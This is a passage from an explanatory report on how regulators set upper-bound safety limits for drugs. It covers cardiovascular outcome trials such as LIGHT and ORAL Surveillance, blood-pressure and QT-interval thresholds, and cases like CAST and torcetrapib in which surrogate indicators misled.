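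The FDA called this increase "nominally" significant, meaning that the calculation did not adjust for the number of outcomes the researchers had looked at, so the increase could have been due to chance. EXAMINE, a shorter trial of alogliptin, found an increase of similar size, although it was not significant. Alogliptin works the same way as saxagliptin, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. In 2016 the FDA added a heart failure warning to the labels of both drugs.

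In the CANVAS trials, patients on canagliflozin had amputations, mostly of toes or part of the foot, at a rate of 6.3 per 1,000 patients a year, against 3.4 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.97, interval 1.41 to 2.75). Nobody had set a limit for this harm. EMPA-REG OUTCOME found no such increase with empagliflozin, a drug of the same class, but its researchers had recorded amputations differently and followed patients for less time. The FDA put a boxed warning on canagliflozin in 2017 and removed it in 2020, after later trials suggested that the risk was real but smaller.

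Both drugs had passed the heart-safety test. These findings emerged only because randomised trials followed thousands of patients for years and recorded other outcomes too. That is a good reason to run large trials, but it also means that a limit on one outcome protects people only from that outcome. A sensible rule would require proof that the main harm is below its limit, along with monitoring that flags any increase in other harms.

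### Naltrexone-bupropion and the leaked result

Naltrexone-bupropion is a weight-loss pill sold as Contrave in the United States and Mysimba in Europe. Two earlier weight-loss drugs, fenfluramine and sibutramine, had left the market after evidence that they harmed the heart. The FDA delayed approving naltrexone-bupropion because the pill slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate in trials. The agency asked for an outcome trial in which the upper bound had to be below 2.0 for approval and below 1.4 by the end of the study. These limits were looser than those for diabetes drugs.

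The trial, called LIGHT, randomised 8,910 overweight or obese people at 266 American centres between June 2012 and January 2013. Their average age was 61, about 85 percent had diabetes, and a third had cardiovascular disease. Half got the drug and half a placebo, and everyone got an online weight-management programme. After 16 weeks, patients who had not lost at least 2 percent of their weight, or whose blood pressure had risen by 10 points and stayed up, had to stop taking their pills, but the researchers continued to follow them.

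At the first interim analysis, in November 2013, there had been 59 major cardiovascular events on placebo and 35 on the drug, a hazard ratio of 0.59 with a confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.90. This easily excluded a doubling of risk. Under the plan, a small team at Orexigen, the drug's developer, would use the result to apply for approval but would not otherwise share it until the trial ended. The FDA also agreed to keep it confidential.

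The result did not stay secret. When the FDA approved the drug in September 2014, it said publicly that far more people inside and outside the company knew the result than the application required. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports that Orexigen had also shared it with additional business partners. The FDA decided that LIGHT could no longer be used to meet the 1.4 limit, though it encouraged the company to finish the trial anyway. In March 2015, Orexigen made the result public in a patent that claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk. News reports presented the result as evidence that the drug protects the heart.

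That same month, the trial's independent monitors had completed their second planned analysis, at 192 events. The hazard ratio was now 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.57 to 1.34, corrected for repeated analyses. In May the academics leading the trial recommended stopping it and released the newer figures to correct the impression the patent had left. By the last patient contact, there had been 243 events and the ratio was 0.95.

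Subtracting each count from the next gives the events in each stretch of the trial:

| Period | Events, placebo | Events, drug | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first look | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
| First look to second look | 43 | 55 | 1.28 |
| Second look to end | 22 | 29 | 1.32 |

After the first look, patients on the drug had more events than those on placebo. For the two later periods combined, the ratio is about 1.29, with an interval of roughly 0.93 to 1.79. The interval includes 1, so this doesn't show that the drug is harmful, but it does show that the early figure was unreliable. Nissen and colleagues, who published the results in 2016, found another sign of luck in the cardiovascular deaths. At the first look, there had been 19 in the placebo group and 5 in the drug group. Of these, 12 in the placebo group and 1 in the drug group were among patients who had already stopped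 taking their pills, so the drug is unlikely to have caused a gap that large.

Knowledge of an early result can distort the events recorded in the rest of a trial, and nobody can correct for this afterwards. Patients who think they are on placebo may leave the trial to get the real drug, and their doctors may prescribe it. A sponsor that likes the early figures has less reason to keep spending money on a study whose later results might be worse.

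Nissen and colleagues refused to count the result as a pass, even though the corrected upper bound was below 1.4 at both the second look (1.34) and the end (1.38). The plan allowed a test against 1.4 only at 378 events, and a leak had ended the trial before then. They also had doubts about how much of the drug patients had taken. People in the drug group took it for a median of 18 weeks but were observed for 121, which would pull the ratio towards 1 if the drug were harmful. When the researchers counted only events during treatment or within 30 days of the last dose, the final ratio was 0.99 and the corrected interval ran from 0.52 to 1.87, which is nowhere near excluding 1.4. That comparison has its own weakness, because people who keep taking a drug may differ from those who keep taking a placebo.

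The FDA then required a new trial, CONVENE. In March 2016 it was under way, with results expected in three to four years, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Controversial Study Evaluating Cardiovascular Safety Of Anti-Obesity Drug Is Inconclusive* (2016). The trial never produced those results. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Naltrexone/Bupropion Cardiovascular Outcomes Study*, which appears to describe the same trial, lists a planned enrolment of about 8,800 people and an actual enrolment of 67.

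European regulators reopened the question of the drug's cardiovascular safety in September 2023. EMA's *Mysimba*, the European Medicines Agency's account of that review, reports no cardiovascular concern for up to 12 months of use but not enough data to judge safety beyond that. The agency kept the drug on the market, but told doctors to reassess patients every year and to stop treatment after a year for patients who had not kept off at least 5 percent of their starting weight. It also made a third outcome trial, INFORMUS, a condition of the drug's licence. Decentrialz's *Effect of Naltrexone Hydrochloride ER and Bupropion Hydrochloride ER Combination* lists a January 2024 start for the trial, a planned enrolment of 8,600 people and an end date of July 2029. The EMA expects results in 2028.

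Some evidence from ordinary medical practice is reassuring. *Cardiovascular safety of fixed-dose extended-release naltrexone/bupropion in clinical practice* (Kyle, Burns and colleagues, 2025) found no increase in major cardiovascular events among people starting the drug compared with people starting lorcaserin, another weight-loss drug. But the patients and their doctors had chosen the treatment, and the researchers say a randomised trial should settle the question.

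The answer will therefore come at least 13 years after approval, if it comes at all. Goldfine's warning about lost urgency applies here, because the sponsor lost nothing when the second stage failed. The FDA demanded another trial, but the drug stayed on sale while the replacement made no progress. A two-stage rule needs a deadline for the second stage and a penalty for missing it.

### Tofacitinib fails

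Tofacitinib is a pill for rheumatoid arthritis that dampens the immune system. The FDA approved it in 2012 and required the company to run a large safety trial afterwards. That trial, ORAL Surveillance, ran from March 2014 to July 2020 and applied a margin of 1.8 separately to major cardiovascular events and to cancers (other than the milder skin cancers).

The trial had 4,362 patients, all aged 50 or over with at least one additional risk factor for heart disease. A third took tofacitinib at 5 milligrams twice a day, a third took 10 milligrams twice a day, and a third had injections of a TNF inhibitor, an older type of arthritis drug. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. In February 2019 the safety monitors noticed more blood clots in the lungs and more deaths at the higher dose, and the patients taking it switched to the lower dose. The trial continued, with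 a median follow-up of four years.

Tofacitinib failed on both counts, as ACC's *Oral Rheumatoid Arthritis Trial*, a summary from the American College of Cardiology, reports:

| Outcome | Tofacitinib, both doses | TNF inhibitor | Hazard ratio | 95% interval | Below 1.8? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events | 3.4% | 2.5% | 1.33 | 0.91 to 1.94 | No | No |
| Cancers | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.48 | 1.04 to 2.09 | No | Yes |

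Under a system based only on alarms, the drug would have failed on cancer but escaped on cardiovascular events.

A shortage of data does not fully explain the cardiovascular failure. With two-thirds of patients on tofacitinib, the event formula gives about 137 events for a harmless drug to have a 90 percent chance of passing, and the trial had 135. However, about 190 events with the same estimate of 1.33 would have been enough to pass. A margin of 1.8 can therefore clear a drug that probably raises risk by a third.

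TNF inhibitors, the comparison drugs, may themselves reduce heart attacks and strokes, so some of the difference could come from their benefit rather than from harm by tofacitinib. Only a placebo group could separate the two. This hardly matters to a doctor choosing between the drugs, since the patient is worse off on tofacitinib either way. The investigators estimated that one additional cancer would occur for every 55 patients who took the lower dose of tofacitinib for five years instead of a TNF inhibitor, and one additional major cardiovascular event for every 113.

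The result also depends on which events count. In *Risk of extended major adverse cardiovascular event endpoints with tofacitinib*, Buch, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial data and included other events caused by blocked arteries, such as hospital admission for unstable angina and operations to reopen heart arteries. The number of events rose from 135 to 197 and the ratio fell to 1.07, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.44. On that definition tofacitinib would have passed. Heart attacks were still more common on the drug, but the added events were not, so including them diluted the difference. When they also included heart failure and blood clots in the veins, the ratio for the higher dose went back up to 1.38, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.85.

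All of these definitions are defensible. A company that could choose among them after seeing the data would have a good chance of finding one that passes, so the outcome has to be fixed in advance along with the margin. An average can also hide differences in risk between groups. Buch and colleagues found the higher cardiovascular risk mainly in patients aged 65 and over and in the roughly 15 percent of trial participants who already had diseased arteries.

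In September 2021 the FDA responded to the failure by strengthening the boxed warning on tofacitinib to cover serious heart problems, cancer, blood clots and death, and by limiting the drug to patients for whom a TNF inhibitor had not worked or had caused intolerable side effects. It applied the same restrictions to two related drugs, baricitinib and upadacitinib, which had not been through a comparable trial. By early 2023 European regulators had told doctors to avoid these drugs in older patients, smokers and people at increased risk of heart disease or cancer unless there was no suitable alternative.

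ORAL Surveillance is the best evidence that an upper-bound trial can detect a harmful product, but patients had been able to get tofacitinib for almost nine years before the FDA restricted it.

### Was the rule worth its cost?

The case against the diabetes rule is that companies ran very large trials and found no drug that raised the risk the FDA was worried about. The trade publication Pink Sheet called the 2008 guidance "controversial" when it reported the guidance's withdrawal in *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*.

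SAVOR-TIMI alone took about 35,000 patient-years. Each patient had to attend visits, take pills that might be placebos, and have any suspected heart attack reviewed by a committee. Money and patients used to prove one drug harmless are not available for testing another, and a small company with a promising drug may not be able to afford a trial of that size.

The FDA's rule required only part of this expense. Meeting the 1.3 limit takes about 611 events, and SAVOR-TIMI and LEADER each collected about twice that. More events give a company a better chance of showing that its drug protects the heart, which is very valuable commercially. If a drug reduces events by 15 percent, a trial with 611 events has about a 50 percent chance of detecting the reduction, compared with about 80 percent for a trial with 1,222.

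Eight clean results are weaker evidence against the need for the rule than they seem. If 31 percent of new diabetes drugs were harmful to the heart, eight drugs picked at random would still all be harmless about one time in twenty. By the rule's own logic, eight passes therefore cannot exclude a harmful share of nearly a third, and because the eight drugs came from only three classes, they amount to fewer than eight independent tests. The true share is probably much lower than that. But critics who take the clean record as proof that the danger was imaginary are treating a failure to find harm as proof of safety, which is the mistake the rule was written to prevent.

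Defenders can also argue that the rule kept harmful drugs out of the trials altogether, because a company that sees a worrying pattern in its early data has little reason to pay for a huge study that its drug will probably fail. This is plausible, but the public record of completed trials can't confirm it, because abandoned drugs don't appear there. The expense would also discourage companies from developing harmless drugs with modest sales prospects, so the argument is weak until someone can count how many harmful and harmless drugs companies abandoned.

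The unexpected benefits are a much stronger argument for the rule. RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* notes that the FDA later approved empagliflozin and liraglutide to reduce the risk of cardiovascular death in people with type 2 diabetes. Doctors had been choosing among diabetes drugs mainly by their effect on blood sugar, and these trials gave them a better reason to prefer some over others. As a rough illustration, patients in SAVOR-TIMI had major cardiovascular events at a rate of about 3.5 percent a year. Among a million such patients, a drug with LEADER's ratio of 0.87 would prevent about 4,500 events a year.

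We shouldn't credit all of that to the safety rule, because some companies might have run these trials anyway to find a new selling point, though they had seldom done so before 2008. The rule looks worthwhile on balance, mainly because of what the trials showed about benefits and about harms that nobody had set a limit on. This supports running large, long randomised trials of products that millions of people will use for years more than it supports making every product meet the same two limits. After several drugs in a class have passed, another trial of the same kind adds much less information.

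### What replaced it

The FDA's advisers reached a similar view in October 2018. According to FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft guidance that replaced the rule, the advisers wanted enough safety data before approval, attention to heart problems beyond blocked arteries, and trials after approval when prompted by warning signs in a drug's own data. The agency withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. When it announced the change, the FDA (2020) credited the old rule with providing reassurance for millions of patients.

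The new draft replaces the margin with minimum amounts of exposure to the drug. Late-stage trials should provide at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, with at least 1,500 people taking it for a year and 500 for two. They should include at least 600 people with cardiovascular disease, 600 over the age of 65 and 500 with moderate to severe kidney disease. The same person can count towards more than one of these groups, but together the groups should contain at least 1,200 different people. Independent reviewers should still confirm cardiovascular events. If there is a specific concern before approval, a company may still have to collect a minimum number of events to rule out a meaningful degree of risk.

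Whether this offers as much protection depends on how many events occur in 4,000 patient-years. At a yearly rate of 1.5 percent, there would be about 60 events on the drug and 120 in total with an equally large comparison group, almost exactly the number the old 1.8 limit required. At 0.5 percent, the total would be about 40, the same as saxagliptin had in 2008. The draft doesn't require a comparison group of equal size, so the actual totals could be lower.

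The new approach relies on warning signs, and with only 40 events, a drug that raises cardiovascular risk by half would usually produce none. With 4,000 patient-years in each group, there would be about an even chance of detecting an increase in amputations as large as the one in CANVAS. Only 500 people are required to take the drug for two years, so a harm that begins in the third year would go almost entirely undetected. The FDA has replaced a costly rule that applied to every drug with a cheaper one that will miss more harms. That may be a reasonable trade for diabetes, where the main drug classes are already well studied, but it would be a poor one for a new kind of product with no such record.

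In May 2026, more than six years after its publication, the FDA's website still labeled the draft "Draft" and "Not for implementation".

Companies still run large outcome trials without the uniform rule, partly because a good result is valuable. In August 2026 the FDA approved tirzepatide for reducing cardiovascular risk in high-risk adults with type 2 diabetes. *FDA Approves Mounjaro to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk in Type 2 Diabetes* (Smith, 2026) describes the supporting trial, which compared tirzepatide with dulaglutide in 13,299 people. Dulaglutide already had an established heart benefit, so to prove that tirzepatide had one too, the company needed only an upper bound showing that it was not unacceptably worse. The hazard ratio was 0.92.

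New kinds of drug still get their own safety trials. Survodutide, an experimental weight-loss drug, acts on the same receptor as liraglutide and also on the receptor for glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. The principal investigator of its outcome trial told Halpern (2026), in *SYNCHRONIZE-CVOT*, that it needed a separate study because of this additional action. The trial enrolled 5,530 people with overweight or obesity and raised cardiovascular risk. *Survodutide Meets CV Safety End Point in SYNCHRONIZE-CVOT* (Steinzor, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.89, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.18, for a broad count of cardiovascular events that included heart failure. That would have met the old 1.3 limit. But about a fifth of the patients on survodutide stopped taking it because of nausea and other stomach or bowel problems, compared with 2 percent on placebo, so the result includes many patients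 who were no longer taking the drug.

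## Has the FDA ever set the limit on an early indicator?

The FDA has set limits on early indicators twice, for blood pressure and for the timing of the heartbeat. In both cases a company has to show that its drug changes the measurement by less than a fixed amount, again using the upper bound. These studies can finish in weeks because they don't have to wait for heart attacks or deaths.

### Three millimetres of mercury

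Some drugs for conditions unrelated to blood pressure, such as naltrexone-bupropion, raise it slightly. FDA's draft guidance *Assessment of Pressor Effects of Drugs* (2022) gives a limit on this effect for drugs that patients take long-term. The limit applies to systolic pressure, the peak pressure in the arteries as the heart contracts, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

The company recruits people like those who will use the drug. Each wears an automatic cuff for 24 hours before treatment, and again after the drug has reached its full effect on blood pressure. The cuff takes a reading at least twice an hour. The FDA recommends at least four weeks of treatment, because drugs that lower blood pressure take about that long to work fully. The company calculates how much the drug has changed the 24-hour average. The upper bound of the two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for that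 change should be below 3 mmHg, and the study should be large enough to show this if the drug has no effect.

The event formula has a counterpart for averages:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (standard deviation / margin)²

Suppose the change between a person's two recordings has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg and half the participants take a placebo. With about 230 people per group, a harmless drug would then have a 90 percent chance of passing. Nissen, commenting on an earlier draft, agreed that a fairly modest sample can show the size of the effect, according to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance to help address blood pressure*.

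A drug that fails can still reach the market. The FDA weighs the rise in blood pressure against the drug's benefit and the availability of other treatments. If the rise is clinically significant, the label carries a warning and advice on monitoring. The agency also allows a different margin when patients' underlying risk or the drug's benefit justifies one. It is much less concerned about small rises from short courses of treatment. In hypertension trials lasting under 12 weeks, it found no excess of cardiovascular events among patients on placebo, whose high blood pressure was untreated.

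### From pressure to heart attacks

The 3 mmHg figure comes from a risk calculation by FDA staff. They took data on 20,957 adults from a national health survey and used a standard equation, built from cohort studies, to predict each person's ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or related death. They then recalculated the risk with everyone's systolic pressure raised in steps of 1 mmHg, up to 7 mmHg. For people at intermediate to high risk, a lasting rise of 3 mmHg added about 0.5 to 1 event per 1,000 patient-years.

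Trial data allow a separate check on the FDA's estimate. *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (Canoy, Nazarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviews a pooled analysis of 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants. Each 5 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure cut major cardiovascular events by 10 percent, and larger reductions cut them proportionally more. If the relationship also holds in reverse, a 3 mmHg rise means a risk ratio of about 1.065. That adds 0.5 events per 1,000 patient-years at a background rate of 7.5 and 1 event at a rate of 15, which agrees well with the FDA's range. At a rate of 22, roughly where the FDA's high-risk group begins, it adds about 1.4, so the FDA's figure may be a little low for the sickest patients.

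This limit is much tighter than the one for diabetes drugs. At a background rate of 15 events per 1,000 patient-years, a risk ratio of 1.3 means 4.5 extra events, while a 3 mmHg rise means about 1, a ratio of 1.065. To exclude that ratio by counting events, a company would need about 10,500 of them, or 700,000 patient-years. That trial isn't realistic, but a company can measure the blood pressure of a few hundred people. However, a drug that damages the heart in some other way could easily pass the blood pressure test.

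The conversion also assumes that a rise in blood pressure caused by a drug is as dangerous as the same difference occurring naturally. Part of the evidence comes from nine cohort studies, which followed people without assigning them treatment. People whose diastolic pressure (the pressure between beats) was 5 mmHg lower had 34 percent fewer strokes and 21 percent less coronary heart disease. The relative difference was similar across the range of pressures studied, including levels doctors consider normal. But people with low blood pressure may be healthier in other ways, so relying on cohort studies alone could be misleading.

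Randomised trials of pressure-lowering drugs largely remove that doubt. The FDA's draft lists four that used a placebo, with groups of nearly equal size within each trial:

| Trial | Extra fall in systolic pressure on treatment | Non-fatal strokes, treatment vs placebo | Non-fatal heart attacks | Cardiovascular deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Administration, 1970 | 31 mmHg | 5 vs 20 | 5 vs 2 | 8 vs 19 |
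| European Working Party, 1985 | 22 mmHg | 13 vs 24 | 19 vs 12 | 42 vs 61 |
| SHEP, 1991 | 12 mmHg | 96 vs 149 | 50 vs 74 | 90 vs 112 |
| Syst-Eur, 1997 | 10 mmHg | 34 vs 57 | 26 vs 31 | 59 vs 77 |

Strokes and cardiovascular deaths fell in all four, while the results for heart attacks were mixed. Some of the benefit appeared within six months to a year. Many kinds of drug produced a benefit, including diuretics, beta blockers and calcium channel blockers, which lower pressure by different mechanisms, so it is less likely that some other property of one kind explains it. Because of this evidence, the FDA lets every pressure-lowering drug carry a claim of reduced cardiovascular risk on its label, even without an outcome trial of its own.

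The most direct evidence about rises in blood pressure is also the weakest. The FDA points to four drugs that raised blood pressure and had harmful cardiovascular effects: the painkillers rofecoxib and celecoxib, the weight-loss drug sibutramine, and torcetrapib, which improved cholesterol readings. But any of them could have caused some of that harm in other ways. The four placebo-controlled trials tested differences of 10 mmHg or more, so the estimate for 3 mmHg assumes the relationship stays proportional at smaller changes. Canoy and colleagues' review supports that assumption, but no trial has directly measured the harm from a 3 mmHg rise.

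### A draft since 2018

The FDA issued its first draft in May 2018 and a revised version, which added the statistical target, in February 2022. It had not finalised the guidance by autumn 2026. In July the FDA's web page still labelled it a draft and "Not for implementation", and the agency's list of that year's guidance, *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, shows no final version in entries up to 20 October.

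The agency nevertheless reviews these studies routinely. An internal FDA procedure, *Interdisciplinary Review Team for Cardiac Safety Studies* (2024), assigns every plan and report for a 24-hour blood pressure study to the specialists who also check heart-rhythm studies. The FDA deliberately copied the heart-rhythm system, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Plans To Standardize Review Of Blood Pressure Effects*.

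The consumer group Public Citizen and two academic physicians want a stricter rule. Their *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance on the Assessment of Pressor Effects* called for cardiovascular safety data before approval of any drug for long-term use that raises systolic pressure by more than 2 mmHg. The FDA's own procedure describes sustained rises of 2 to 3 mmHg as enough to increase risk.

The gap between 2 and 3 mmHg matters less than it seems. In a study with 90 percent power to exclude 3 mmHg, a drug passes only if its estimated effect is below about 1.2 mmHg, so one that truly raises pressure by 2 mmHg would pass about one time in five. The main disagreement is over what happens next. Public Citizen wants evidence about heart attacks before the drug goes on sale, while the FDA will often settle for a warning. Public Citizen has the better case for a drug that millions of healthy people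 might take for years, but its requirement would make little sense for a cancer drug.

### Ten milliseconds

The heart-rhythm limit is older and has been in regular use for two decades. An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity. The QT interval is the time on that trace from the start of the signal that makes the heart's main pumping chambers contract until they have finished resetting for the next beat. It lasts roughly 400 milliseconds and shortens as the heart speeds up, so researchers correct it for heart rate and call the result QTc.

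Some drugs delay the reset, most often by blocking a channel called hERG that lets potassium out of heart cells. A long delay can set off torsade de pointes, a fast, abnormal rhythm that can cause sudden death. Several drugs left the market because of this risk. The harm is rare rather than slow, but regulators face the same shortage of events. Trials before approval almost never record a case, even for drugs known to be dangerous, and doctors often report the first cases only after large numbers of people have taken the drug.

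Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a common test through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which published it in *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005). Usually, healthy volunteers take the drug, including doses well above the normal one where that is safe, and researchers record ECGs at set times. At each time they compare the average change in QTc on the drug with the average change on placebo. The study is called negative, which is the reassuring result, if the upper bound on the largest of these differences is below 10 milliseconds.

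This bound is the top of a one-sided 95 percent interval, or equivalently a two-sided 90 percent interval, so its multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96. A drug exactly at the margin could therefore pass up to one time in twenty, compared with one in forty under the diabetes rule.

ICH's concern starts at an average effect of about 5 milliseconds. Drugs below that level do not appear to cause torsade. Between 5 and 20 the evidence is inconclusive, though some of these drugs have caused it, and above 20 the risk is substantially higher. ICH set the bound at 10 to give reasonable assurance that the average effect is no more than about 5, but the bound does this only for studies of a certain precision. If the standard error is 3 milliseconds, a drug with an estimate above 5 fails, but if it is 1.3, a drug with an estimate of 7.8 can pass. As with the diabetes limits, a more precise study therefore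 allows a drug with a larger real effect to pass.

### Proof that the study could have seen an effect

Careless measurement can hide a harm here too. If technicians misread the ECGs in a way that hides small changes, the estimate will be close to zero and the interval may still be narrow.

ICH addresses this with a positive control, a treatment already known to produce the effect. One group of volunteers takes it, usually as a single dose of the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which lengthens QTc slightly. If the study doesn't detect that known effect, then finding no effect from the new drug isn't evidence that the drug has none.

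EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022), a set of official questions and answers, gives two conditions. The lower bound on the control's effect must be above zero, which shows that the study detected an effect. The study must also be able to detect an effect as small as 5 milliseconds. A company can show this with a control whose lower bound is above 5, or with a weaker control whose estimated effect is close to 5. The size and timing of the effect should match what earlier studies of the same control found. A control with a very large effect is weaker evidence that the study can detect small effects, because even a crude study would detect a very large one.

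*Evaluation of eritoran tetrasodium* reports on one such test, a trial of eritoran in 200 volunteers. The positive control lengthened QTc by up to 11.4 milliseconds, with a lower bound above 5 from two to eight hours after the dose. Eritoran's largest average effect was 2.1 milliseconds, and the upper bound on that effect never exceeded 4.6, so the researchers could exclude even a 5-millisecond effect.

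*Treatment with Volanesorsen, a 2′-O-Methoxyethyl-Modified Antisense Oligonucleotide Targeting APOC3 mRNA* reports a less clear-cut result for another drug. The largest effect was 3.0 milliseconds, with a 90 percent interval of 0.8 to 5.2. The drug passed comfortably, although the interval excludes zero. The researchers saw no pattern suggesting a real effect, and the largest of many differences tends to be above zero by chance.

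In its blood pressure draft, the FDA considers a positive control "generally not needed", though useful when related drugs are known to raise blood pressure. It does recommend blood samples to check that patients took their pills, which would catch one common reason a study misses a harm. A positive control would also catch faulty cuffs and mistakes in the analysis, so leaving it out saves money but makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

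### Using the dose to replace volunteers

The original QT design was expensive. The upper bound had to stay below 10 milliseconds at every time point, so noisy data at a single time point could fail a harmless drug, and companies needed many volunteers to prevent that. Since a revision in December 2015, ICH has accepted a different main analysis. Researchers plot the change in QTc against the drug's concentration in each person's blood, combining all doses and times, and fit a line. They use the line to estimate the effect at the highest concentration that patients are likely to reach, for example when kidney disease or another medicine slows the drug's removal. The upper bound on that estimate has to be below 10 milliseconds.

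*FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) examined 424 QT study reports that the FDA had reviewed since 2016. Studies that relied on exposure-response analysis had 35 to 67 percent fewer participants, depending on the design. Companies can often do this analysis with data from their first small trials in humans. It also estimates the QT effect in patients with unusually high drug levels, which *Evaluation of clinical cardiac safety of zilurgisertib* describes as more informative than a simple positive or negative result.

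Companies can omit the positive control if they test concentrations at least twice as high as patients would plausibly reach. An effect that might be too small to detect at the normal dose should be larger at a much higher one. *No Evidence of QTc Interval Prolongation With Baxdrostat Treatment* reports tests of up to 32 milligrams of a blood pressure drug whose highest dose under study for patients is 2 milligrams. If such high concentrations are unsafe or unattainable, companies can support the human results with laboratory tests of the hERG channel and an animal study. The study of nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Paxlovid, had only ten volunteers and reached 1.5 times the relevant concentration. The FDA accepted it because the laboratory and monkey results were also negative.

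This depends on knowing how the effect arises. With macimorelin, a drug that Ji and colleagues discuss, QTc lengthening lagged, for unknown reasons, behind the drug's concentration in the blood. A model fitted to the single high dose in the main study could have underestimated the effect at lower doses. Reviewers noticed this only because an earlier trial had tested several doses.

### Does the test flag harmless drugs?

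The QT limit flags drugs that may never cause torsade. ICH calls the QT interval an "imperfect biomarker", and a positive study does not mean that a drug is dangerous, since the drug's effects on other channels in the heart may change the risk. Critics worry that companies abandon promising drugs, choose inferior ones with cleaner ECGs, or pay too little attention to other kinds of harm, a concern that Ji and colleagues acknowledge.

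One reply is that the test was never meant to decide whether a drug is approved. When a result is positive but the average effect is below 20 milliseconds, later trials monitor patients' ECGs more closely and show how often they develop dangerously long intervals. Of the 424 reports, 70 concerned drugs that lengthened QTc. Ji and colleagues, who work at the FDA, also report that no drug has left the American market because of torsade since the agency adopted the guideline.

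That record is impressive after the earlier withdrawals, but it measures only one kind of mistake, which is letting a dangerous drug through. A test strict enough to reject every drug with the slightest effect would have the same record. Companies have also learned to avoid molecules that block hERG before testing them in people, so some drugs are dropped before they reach the FDA. Nobody has counted how many of those would have been safe and useful. The two-step design is still sound because it uses a cheap test to decide which drugs need closer study, but it does damage when a company treats the first result as final.

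### What came before the numbers

In both cases, researchers understood how the indicator leads to the harm before the FDA set a limit. High blood pressure strains and damages arteries, and a delayed electrical reset leaves heart cells prone to firing at the wrong moment. The FDA needed that knowledge to assume that a rise in blood pressure is harmful whatever drug causes it, and to accept tests on a single potassium channel as evidence about sudden death.

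The link between the early indicator and the harm had been measured in both cases, but much better for blood pressure than for the QT interval. Because the FDA can convert 3 mmHg into a number of extra heart attacks and strokes, critics can argue that the number is too high. Nobody can make that conversion for 10 milliseconds of QT prolongation. ICH relies on the observation that drugs with effects below about 5 milliseconds do not appear to cause torsade, a dangerous heart rhythm, and concedes that their risk may be too small to detect.

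The measurements also had to be precise. Clinic blood pressure readings vary with meals, stress and the time of day, and staff tend to round them. Averaging 48 or more automatic readings removes much of that noise. *Effects of phentermine / topiramate extended-release, phentermine, and placebo* notes that such averages also track cardiovascular risk more closely than clinic readings do. An effect of 5 milliseconds is little more than 1 percent of the QT interval, so detecting it takes repeated ECGs and skilled readers who do not know which treatment each volunteer received.

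All this knowledge came from counting actual harm. The Veterans Administration published its trial 48 years before the FDA's first draft on blood pressure, and the QT guideline followed deaths among patients taking approved drugs. A company can use an early indicator instead of an outcome trial for a new drug only because earlier drugs went through outcome trials or injured the people who took them. For a new kind of product with no such history, researchers would first have to count the harm itself in at least some of its users.

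## When does an early indicator mislead?

An early indicator misleads when a product changes it without changing the harm in the way the indicator suggests. The usual argument for an indicator is that people with worse readings later suffer more of the harm. This correlation can identify who is at risk, but a regulator needs to know whether a product that changes the reading also changes the risk. Rosiglitazone, for example, improved blood sugar without any sign of protecting the heart. In two other large trials, drugs improved the indicator but more patients died.

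### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives.

The trial's main comparison included only patients in whom a drug had already improved the indicator. Patients first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a portable recorder counted their extra beats. By the end of March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients (*Preliminary report*, 1989). A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and these patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

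After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, a risk ratio of 2.5 (interval 1.6 to 4.5). For non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, the ratio was 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count of deaths as 63 of 755 on the two drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that a second trial continued with moricizine but also ended early, after too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug.

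All three drugs would easily have passed a limit on extra heartbeats. Counting deaths showed that encainide and flecainide were harmful, and the harm was so large that 78 deaths were enough to reveal it.

CAST enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied its findings too broadly, to patients with heart conditions the trial never studied. The link between an indicator and a harm can differ between groups of patients, so evidence that an indicator misleads in one group may not apply to another.

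### Better cholesterol, more deaths

Torcetrapib was designed to improve cholesterol by raising HDL, the kind that people with less heart disease tend to have more of, and lowering LDL, the kind that builds up in artery walls. The ILLUMINATE trial gave 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk either torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. After a year, HDL had risen 72 percent and LDL had fallen 25 percent in the patients taking torcetrapib.

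The investigators ended the torcetrapib trial early, after a median of 550 days. The hazard ratio was 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) for cardiovascular events and 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19) for death from any cause. Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018) report in *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* that torcetrapib added 1.2 percentage points to the share of patients with an event and 0.4 to the share who died.

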